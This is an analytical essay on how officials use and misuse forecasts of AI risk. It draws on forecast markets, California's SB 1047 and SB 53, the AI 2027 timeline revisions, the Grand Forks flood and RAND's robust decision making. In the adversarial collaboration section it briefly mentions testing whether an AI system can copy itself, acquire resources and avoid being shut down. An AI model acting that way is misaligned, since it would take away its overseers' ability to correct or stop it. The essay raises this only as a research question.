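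Forecasters who start from officials' questions may miss new dangers, though, because officials tend to ask about problems that are already part of their job, and a new one may not be part of anyone's job. People outside government still need to forecast the dangers that officials haven't asked about.

Samotin's interviewees also proposed changes inside the agencies. Many thought analysts would quickly have a reason to use the forecasts if a senior official asked to see them. Others wanted a permanent office to take charge of the market. Ten suggested the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and eight the National Intelligence Council, although the council had already given up the market once. Without a budget and an explicit duty to run the market, an office could give it up again.

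Sixty percent of the interviewees would require analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would comply only as a formality. Even so, the rule would reduce the personal risk to analysts of using a forecast, since nobody could easily blame them for following the rule.

Water agencies get similar protection from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and runs many American dams. When the Corps certifies a technique as good practice, a manager who uses it can defend herself to regulators and politicians. Rayner and colleagues recommend building forecasts into the models and procedures that agencies already trust, so that using forecasts no longer counts as an experiment. By 2017, forecasters and water managers in the Pacific Northwest were choosing assumptions and interpreting results together, but managers still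 often treated seasonal forecasts only as background for their plans.

Corps staff said that an innovation takes 10 to 15 years to enter normal practice. If an agency began certifying a method of forecasting AI risk at the end of 2026, at that pace the method would be in normal use between 2036 and 2041, perhaps too late for the first major harm that LEAP's experts expect.

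## When disputed forecasts block a decision

At the water agencies and intelligence offices, forecasts had too little influence to delay any decisions. But a policy can also depend so heavily on a forecast that nobody can settle it until the dispute over the forecast ends.

### How the argument stops the decision

Suppose a minister justifies a proposed licensing law with a forecast that AI has a 5% chance of causing a particular disaster. A company that dislikes the law could argue that licences would cost too much or do little good, but it may find it easier to dispute the 5%. If it discredits the forecast, the minister loses the justification for the law, and the company never has to say how much danger it would accept. The minister replies with a second study. The company's experts challenge its assumptions and produce a third, which puts the risk at 1%. The law is not passed while the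 dispute continues, which is what the company wanted.

Research can bring the two sides' forecasts closer without ending the dispute. Suppose the law would remove the whole risk, and is worth passing only if the probability of harm without it is above 3%. The minister, who forecasts 5%, would conclude that the law is worth passing, while the company, which forecasts 1%, would conclude that it isn't. If years of research moved their forecasts to 4% and 2%, the gap would halve, but they would still disagree about the law because their forecasts would still be on opposite sides of 3%.

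Even if both sides agree on the forecast, they may disagree about the law because they estimate its cost differently. Suppose that, after years of work on the forecast, the minister and the company agree on a 3% probability of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The minister thinks the law would cost $1 billion, which makes the break-even probability 1%, so she supports it. The company adds $4 billion for lost innovation, which raises the break-even probability to 5%, so it opposes the law.

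Robert Lempert, who led RAND's 2013 brief on deciding without predictions, says in his 2021 slides *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* that competing analyses contribute to gridlock. He adds that disagreements over values often become disagreements over facts. As an example, he cites Dan Kahan's research on American opinion, which found that people who know more science are more divided over whether humans are warming the planet.

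### Sarewitz's argument that research can make it worse

Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, looked at disputes over climate change, nuclear waste and genetically modified crops. Governments had paid for a great deal of research to settle them, but they had often grown. He argues that nature is complicated enough that even good, honest researchers in different fields find different facts, and each side can build a respectable case from the facts that suit it. He calls this an "excess of objectivity".

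In one case, oceanographers wanted to measure global warming by sending sound waves across the ocean, but biologists feared the sound would harm whales. A National Research Council study could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took the study as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as support for their objections.

Sarewitz also argues that stated uncertainty grows with the political stakes. In 1985 government seismologists forecast a 95% chance of a mid-sized earthquake by 1993 near Parkfield, a thinly populated part of California. Few people had a reason to challenge the forecast, and the earthquake hadn't happened by the end of 2003. The stakes were much higher at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. For over a decade, research for the Department of Energy estimated that water flowed through the rock at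 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year, low enough to meet the safety standard. Under political pressure, the department then dug a tunnel and sampled the rock directly. Seven outside experts later estimated the flow at 1 to 30 millimetres a year.

A dispute can make a forecast more accurate even as it makes the decision harder. Here, the wider range was probably the more accurate one. The narrow range came from the agency that wanted the site to open, and the agency's critics forced the test that cast doubt on that range.

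Sarewitz proposes arguing about values first, through politics. He points to the Florida recount in the 2000 presidential election. The certified margin was 537 votes, and officials had left more than 175,000 unclear ballots uncounted. A newspaper's later recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for a valid ballot. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true count, and most Americans accepted the result because they accepted the process. For environmental disputes, he half-seriously suggests a "quiet period" in which anyone who makes a scientific claim in public must also declare their values and interests.

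The comparison with Florida is imperfect because somebody had to become president in January, while no such deadline forces a government to regulate AI. A political settlement can also be reversed. Congress and President Bush approved the Yucca Mountain site in 2002 despite the growing uncertainty, and the Obama administration moved to abandon it in 2010.

Sarewitz goes too far when he calls scientific inquiry "inherently unsuitable for helping to resolve political disputes" in a shorter version of his argument for American Scientist. Lempert and colleagues describe a 2007 debate over whether to renew federal terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, while RAND's model usually showed a saving. The difference came mainly from the two agencies' assumption that Congress would give uninsured property owners nothing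 after a large attack. Almost any other assumption about that compensation reversed their answer. Congress renewed the programme. This is RAND's account of its own influence, but it suggests that analysis can help when both sides want to know the same thing and somebody can find the assumption behind their disagreement.

### Whether discussion closes the gap on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such assumptions about AI in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of work in April and May 2023 by 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group consisted of AI safety specialists and other researchers who knew the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly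 about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The participants read background material, debated online and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The full report, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, gives these estimates:

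| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

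The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. Participants and staff suggested about 250 "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, or a similar group would find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expects the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

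Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how informative the better cruxes were. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the crux event will happen. If it does, she raises her estimate to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, she lowers it to 0.4%. That is a big change for her, but even 3.4% is far below 25%.

The groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Research that answered one group's questions would often not change the other's views.

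Differences in longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups gave similar chances of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

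This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how far apart experts usually are. But no bill depended on the outcome and the participants still disagreed, so people can disagree this much without a commercial or political reason. The participants may have had other motives. One reader of the institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if their forecasts are right, their work is some of the most important in history.

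People who disagree about a forecast may still favour the same policy. The two groups gave median estimates of 32% and 1% for the chance that, before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. One sceptic said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance were both "too damn high", so governments should respond to them in the same way.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) includes no probability of catastrophe and doesn't call the danger small. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a disaster before acting. He objected mostly to the bill's design. He thought that covering only large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" about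 smaller ones, and he objected that the bill's rules didn't depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

He also objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". This is close to asking for a forecast, but he didn't say what trajectory would have justified signing. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that leading AI researchers had helped to write the bill and that any suggestion it lacked empirical evidence was "patently absurd". He added that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

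Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and other experts for the analysis (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li had herself criticised SB 1047 (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. Newsom had asked where AI was heading, and much of the group's advice was about how to find out. The National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists the main recommendations as evidence-based policymaking, transparency, reporting of harmful incidents, and thresholds that adapt as the technology changes.

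Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version. The details below about SB 1047 come from Wiener's office and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Those about SB 53 come from AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and from BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

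| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that cost over $100 million to train | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Test for the ability to cause critical harm, add safeguards, be able to switch the model off | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of risk assessments, report serious incidents |
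| Sanctions | Liability if a model causes harm or an imminent threat | Civil penalties of up to $1 million |

SB 53 doesn't settle the dispute over how likely a catastrophe is. Its opening findings cite the experts' report and state only that "there is concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

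One explanation for the change is that the evidence was never the main obstacle. SB 53 still covers only models trained with enormous computing power, the approach Newsom had criticised. But it dropped SB 1047's duty to be able to switch models off and its liability for harm. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had opposed SB 1047 as "unworkable restrictions". One of the bill's sponsors blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry".

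But Newsom's position can be consistent. Publishing documents costs much less than liability, so a smaller or less certain benefit can justify requiring it. A badly chosen threshold also does less damage in a disclosure law. From 2027, a state department must review SB 53's definitions every year, which partly addresses his complaint that regulation has to keep pace with the technology. Industry opposition alone wasn't decisive either. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the trade group TechNet as opposing SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, although it notes that some groups may not have updated their positions after recent changes.

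The case doesn't show whether the new evidence or a lighter burden on companies led to the signature, because the evidence and the bill changed together. If the legislature had sent SB 1047 back unchanged with the experts' report attached, a signature would have shown that the evidence mattered. A signature on SB 53 in 2024, before the report existed, would have suggested that the objection was to the burden on companies.

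### The American dispute of autumn 2026

In 2026, people in the AI industry asked the federal government to put limits on it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

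In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture". The term means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The accusation is about motives, and it could be true even if the forecasts of danger are correct.

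Amodei's plan covers frontier laboratories, so Anthropic and its closest competitors would bear much of the cost. But those companies can also best afford the assessments, and a newcomer would face the same rules on reaching the frontier. One way to test whether the large companies mainly want to burden small rivals would be to offer them a version that exempts smaller developers for longer, as SB 53's revenue limit does. A company with that motive would lose interest in the plan.

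Trump's statements changed during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

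His account of the risk changed more than his position on strict regulation. If doubts about the danger had been the main obstacle, taking it more seriously should have made him more willing to regulate. His condition about China suggests that he was also weighing what the United States would lose by slowing down. That loss depends partly on values and partly on a different forecast, how far China would catch up. Evidence about that might change his position more than another estimate of catastrophe.

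This reading relies on a few public remarks made to different audiences. A president can oppose "robust" regulation and still accept some rules. Amodei's plan was only weeks old at the start of December, so it is too early to call the dispute gridlock.

### Recognising a dispute that better forecasts won't settle

The best evidence of whether a disputed forecast is blocking a decision would come from changing either the forecast or the policy while the other stays the same. If officials change their position after a new forecast, the forecast mattered. If they accept a cheaper version of the policy, they were objecting to the cost. Private records would also help, because a politician who publicly asks for more research may have told her staff that no result would change her vote.

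Outsiders rarely have such evidence, but several signs suggest that another forecast won't end a dispute:

- **Nobody will name a result that would change their position.** Newsom asked for a trajectory analysis without saying what it would have to show.
- **Both sides claim the same study.** The oceanographers and biologists did this with the whale report.
- **Someone's view of the risk changes, but their policy doesn't.** Trump's statements partly fit this pattern.
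- **All the forecasts are on the same side of the break-even probability.** If even the sceptics' figure justifies the policy, the opposition must have another cause.
- **The evidence would arrive too late.** Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to vote on a bill this year.

None of these is proof, since a careful official may be unable to name a decisive result when the question is hard. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals, which allows a finer check. Forecasts can help with disagreements about facts and causes, but not with moral ones.

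An adviser could also ask each party to write down whether it would support the policy if the risk were 0.1%, 1% or 10%. If both would support it at 10% and oppose it at 0.1%, their disagreement is about the probability, and research on it may help. If one party gives the same answer at all three levels, such research won't change its position. The two sides would do better to bargain over the policy's costs and exemptions, or to look for a policy that performs acceptably whichever forecast is right.

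## When officials rely too firmly on one forecast

Officials can end a dispute by choosing one forecast and planning as if it were certain. This lets them make a decision, but they may be unprepared if the forecast is wrong.

### How a range becomes a single date

Suppose researchers give a 50% chance that AI able to run a whole cyberattack unaided arrives by 2030, a 10% chance that it arrives by 2027, and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2045. An adviser tells the minister that it is "expected around 2030". The finance ministry needs a single date for its spreadsheet, so it enters 2030, and officials schedule a new testing laboratory to open in 2029. Each person has simplified only a little, but nobody has planned for the 10% chance that the AI arrives by 2027. Once contracts and jobs depend on the 2030 date, people also have a reason to keep believing it.

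Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, uses "incredible certitude" to describe exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. One of his examples in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) is the Congressional Budget Office's March 2010 estimate that the health care legislation then before Congress would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although the true figure depended on how employers, insurers and patients would respond to new rules.

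Manski thinks this is because Congress wants a single figure and both parties accept the office's. He repeats a story in which President Lyndon Johnson told an economist who offered him a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A range would also let each side quote whichever end it liked.

Manski's examples show false precision, but they don't show how much harm it does. An agreed figure is also useful because it lets a legislature vote instead of arguing over projections. But people who work with the figure every day can forget that they only agreed to treat it as exact.

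### How often confident officials are right

Officials may not add the uncertainty that a forecast leaves out, because they tend to be too sure of their own judgement. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials, who were attending military colleges in North America and Europe, each read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

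| How likely officials thought a statement was | How often such statements were true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| 10% | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

Even when officials gave a probability of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They generally gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, so they knew something about the subjects. But they were so overconfident that 68% of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

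They also leaned towards believing whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions the sum averaged 110%. A minister who asks only "How likely is rapid AI progress?" may therefore get a higher figure than one who asks her advisers to divide 100% between slow, moderate and rapid progress.

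Some officials spent about two minutes before the survey reading how overconfident earlier groups had been, and this training helped. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained officials' score and 0.25, but the trained officials still did worse on average than if they had answered 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so it isn't clear how long the improvement lasts.

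These were quick answers, mostly about present facts, though the officials were even more overconfident about the future. Carefully prepared analysis can have the opposite problem. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts weren't confident enough.

Overconfidence of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose an official is 90% sure that AI progress will be slow, and a $1 billion programme would save $5 billion if it is rapid. The programme is worth its cost only if the chance of rapid progress is above 20%, so she rejects it. If judgements like hers are right only 57% of the time, the chance of rapid progress is 43%, and the programme would save $2.15 billion on average, more than twice its cost.

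Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% judgement as closer to 60%, and a 10% judgement as closer to 40%. This advice suits questions like those in his survey, but it would be a bad rule for rare events. An official who applied it to LEAP's estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would raise that estimate more than a hundredfold without any new evidence about AI.

### The Grand Forks flood of 1997

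In April 1997 the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, across the river in Minnesota. The National Weather Service (1998) later assessed its own forecasts. On 27 February it had predicted that the river would peak at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet if a normal amount did. The record, set in 1979, was 48.8 feet.

The 49-foot figure was not a maximum. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, a chapter of the assessment, lists 12 years between 1980 and 1997 in which forecasters issued such an outlook. In six of them, including 1997, the river reached or passed the outlook's higher figure. *El Niño Policy Issues*, a page from the online textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century, draws on an analysis by Roger Pielke, who interviewed local decision-makers a month after the flood. The page puts the usual uncertainty in the outlooks at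 about 10%, or 4.9 feet in this case, but the published outlook didn't include that figure.

Some people thought the river would peak between 47.5 and 49 feet. Others expected exactly 49 feet, and on 8 April the *Grand Forks Herald* reported that experts were forecasting "a maximum 49-foot crest". Although 49 feet would be a record, it was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 flood, which the city had survived, so many people felt ready.

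The forecasters helped fix the figure of 49 feet in people's minds. According to the National Weather Service's timetable, they repeated it in two March updates and then almost daily in April. On 3 April their model suggested a peak well below 49 feet, but they were reluctant to lower the figure. Then a blizzard brought one to three inches of precipitation, more than the outlook had assumed. The forecasters stopped saying that the figure assumed normal precipitation, but they kept citing 49 feet for another week while they assessed the storm's effects.

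On 14 April forecasters raised the forecast to 50 feet, and over the next four days they raised it to 54, mostly by half a foot or a foot at a time. Each time, crews set out to add "just one more foot" to the emergency levees, until it was too late to protect critical buildings and higher neighbourhoods instead. The levees failed when the river was between 51.6 and 53 feet, and the river peaked at 54.35. MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) reports that most of the two cities' 60,000 people had to leave. The damage there came to about $3.6 billion, although nobody died as a direct result.

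The outlook's past errors would have been a useful warning. Suppose that, given those errors, the possible peaks follow a bell curve centred on 49 feet, with a standard deviation of 4.9 feet. The chance of a peak above 52 feet, roughly where the levees failed, is then about 27%. If any flood that high would do $3.6 billion of damage, the expected loss was nearly $1 billion. This estimate is crude, but it would have justified planning for the levees to fail.

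Pielke argues that misusing a prediction can do more harm than having none. This is hard to show for Grand Forks, because the outlook also did some good. The US Army Corps of Engineers used it to obtain $8 million for early flood protection in the region, and at most other places on the river the peak was within a foot or two of the outlook.

Publishing a range may not be enough to prevent such misreadings. Some users told the assessors they preferred a single best estimate, while others wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value. The assessors recommended calculating the chance that a flood would exceed each forecast level. By then, the forecasters had lost some of the public's trust, and one resident had painted "49 feet my A--" on a ruined house.

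### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

AI forecasts can lose their qualifications in the same way. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human experts during 2027. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians at the time as 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland.

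The most likely year can be well before the median. Suppose there is a 10% chance a technology arrives in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 45% spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance the technology arrives in another year, and the median is 2029. When the forecasters published new estimates around the start of 2026, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median, which exaggerated the change.

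A hypothetical ministry needs two years to build a laboratory for testing AI. It wants the laboratory open a year before AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and it uses Kokotajlo's median as the date when such AI will arrive. The April 2026 figure below comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), which moved its authors' medians about a year and a half earlier. The November figure comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), whose authors give a 35–65% chance that such AI arrives before 2028.

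| Date of forecast | Expected arrival | When building must start | What the ministry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | Mid-2025 | Prepares to build |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | December 2027 | Stops work |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2026 | Starts again |
| November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | Around the end of 2024 | Finds that it is too late |

A ministry that followed Lifland's medians of 2031, 2035 and about mid-2033 would never have started on a laboratory. One that began in mid-2025 and ignored every later revision would have its laboratory by mid-2027, but partly by luck. If the dates had kept moving later, it would have paid for the laboratory years before it needed one.

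The forecasters had become more confident shortly before their biggest surprise. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* used three methods to estimate when AI could replace an AI company's human programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave almost the same answer, and he became slightly more confident in it. But he had chosen the inputs for each method himself, and the team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its views.

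Less than three months later METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The AI Futures Project worked out that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even its most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

A ministry that planned only for 2027 now would be repeating the mistake. The new forecast relies most heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A briefing could easily leave out that condition, as happened with "normal precipitation" at Grand Forks, and a government considering a slowdown especially needs to know about it. The forecast is still a good reason to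 prepare for 2027, though it doesn't justify cancelling every project that would take longer.

### Confidence in slow progress

Officials who relied on a forecast of slow progress would have done worse. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed about when AI would solve an unsolved maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, which AI agents had found (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026).

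When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", Todd reports. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it scored 40% a year earlier and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

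A research ministry that planned around a forecast of 2054 would have had no reason in 2025 to ask how it would check or pay for mathematics done by machines.

Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the scenario, the Chinese government also brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but Lifland and Kokotajlo saw no sign of that in August. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters who expected more progress in 2025 than there was. Officials therefore can't correct AI forecasts by moving every date in the same direction.

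### Deciding what went wrong

After a forecast fails, officials need to know whether to change the forecast or the way they use it. At Grand Forks, both needed to change. The river peaked 5.35 feet above the 49-foot outlook, an error of about 11%, which was close to normal for such outlooks. Treating 49 feet as a maximum was a misuse of the outlook, since a city that had planned for the usual error would have been much better prepared.

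The forecasting method also had a serious flaw. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, forecasters converted the river's flow into a height by extending a curve beyond the largest flow anyone had measured there. The river behaved differently at record levels, and the height they calculated from their simulated flow was about 3.8 feet too low. Better-informed users couldn't have corrected this error, but forecasters could have warned them that the curve was a guess at those levels.

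The newspapers' confusion over *AI 2027* came mostly from misusing the forecast, since *AI 2027* had stated its uncertainty. But the year in its title probably added to the confusion.

Unlikely things sometimes happen even when a forecast is sound, so Todd's 7% for the maths problem is weak evidence about his judgement on its own. His early forecasts for other AI benchmarks also underestimated progress, which is stronger evidence of a mistake. But all these forecasts depended on the overall pace of AI progress, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated surprises would be.

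Bayes' rule gives a way to judge how much an unlikely outcome should count against a forecast. Suppose that in August 2026 an official was 80% confident in the AI Futures Project's model, which gave the November speed-up a 4% chance. She gave the other 20% to rival models, which would have given it a 30% chance. After learning of the speed-up, her confidence in the project's model should be:

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 35%

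If the rival models had also given the speed-up only a 4% chance, her confidence should have stayed at 80%. After a surprise, an official should lose confidence in a forecast only to the extent that another credible view gave the outcome a higher chance.

### Warning signs in a briefing paper

An official usually sees a forecast only after several people have shortened it. These signs suggest that they have removed something she needs:

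| In the briefing paper | What to ask |
|---|---|
| A date or probability with no range | How far out were earlier forecasts of this kind? |
| "Expected in 2030" | Is that the most likely year, the median, or the latest plausible date? |
| No stated conditions | What does the forecast assume that governments and companies will do? |
| A figure repeated from earlier papers | Has anyone checked it since? |
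| Several small revisions in the same direction | Why not make a larger revision now? |
| A probability for only one outcome | How likely are the alternatives? |
| Several methods that agree | Which data and assumptions do they share? |
| A danger only slightly worse than the last one | What happens if it is much worse? |

Repeated small revisions in one direction are a warning that a forecast may still be too low or too high, because forecasters who expect to revise a figure again should make the whole change at once. At Grand Forks, forecasters raised the predicted river level in small steps because they only gradually realised that their curve was wrong. By the third or fourth increase, the city could reasonably have prepared for a higher level than the latest forecast.

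Sarma and colleagues warn against building plans around "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". An official can test for this by asking what the plan would achieve if the AI system arrived three years earlier or ten years later than forecast. If nobody in the ministry has worked that out, the plan probably depends on the date being right.

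## Choosing a policy without agreeing on the probability

An official can ask what her plan would achieve if AI arrived three years early, and what it would achieve if AI arrived ten years late, without deciding which is more likely. Robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed around 2000, applies that question to hundreds or thousands of possible futures. The aim is to find a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across many plausible futures even if it isn't the best in any of them. People who disagree about what will happen can sometimes agree on such a policy.

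### How robust decision making works

Predict-then-act starts with a forecast and ends with a policy. Lempert and colleagues run the analysis backwards. They start with a policy that somebody has proposed and look for the futures in which it fails:

1. Officials and the people their decision affects agree on their goals, then list the policies they could adopt and the things they don't know. They also decide what would count as failure.
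2. Analysts run a computer model of each policy hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time. Each run represents one plausible future.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures where a policy fails from those where it succeeds.
4. Officials use those conditions to improve the policy or invent a new one, and the analysts test it in the same way.
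5. Officials compare what each remaining policy gains and gives up, and choose one.

The analysis can start without agreement on how likely each future is. At the end, officials still have to judge whether the conditions under which a policy would fail are likely enough to matter, but that question is much narrower than what the future will be like.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, gives an example based on Boston's water supply. Researchers defined the existing reservoirs as inadequate if they had less than a 95% chance of meeting demand in a given year, then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make them inadequate. This sorts every possible climate into "too dry" or "wet enough", so climate scientists need to estimate only how likely "too dry" is, not produce a detailed regional forecast. The drawback, Helgeson points out,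 is that "too dry" covers both narrow and severe failures to meet the target.

The ministry in the previous section, which needed two years to build a laboratory and wanted it open a year before AI matched top experts, could simplify its question in the same way. Its plan fails if such AI arrives within three years, so it needs the probability of that and can ignore arguments about whether the median date is 2031 or 2035.

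### Two cases from RAND

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, drew up a long-range plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan ignored climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures running to 2030. The agency counted it as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. It failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

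Of the six uncertain factors in the model, three explained the failures, and only in combination. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching underground stores had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. The analysts then compared the original plan with others, including these:

| Plan | High-cost futures out of 200 |
|---|---|
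| The 2005 plan on a fixed schedule | About 120 |
| The same plan, with a check every five years and corrective action if the gap between supply and demand passes a set limit | About 30 |
| The same checks, plus more recycling and more storage of surplus water | 25 |

The agency chose the last of these plans. Almost all the improvement came from the regular checks, which required no extra building at the start. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the result. That makes sense, because a sceptic would expect the checks never to trigger corrective action. But the improvement is a model's estimate, which assumes that the agency will keep checking for 25 years and act when it should.

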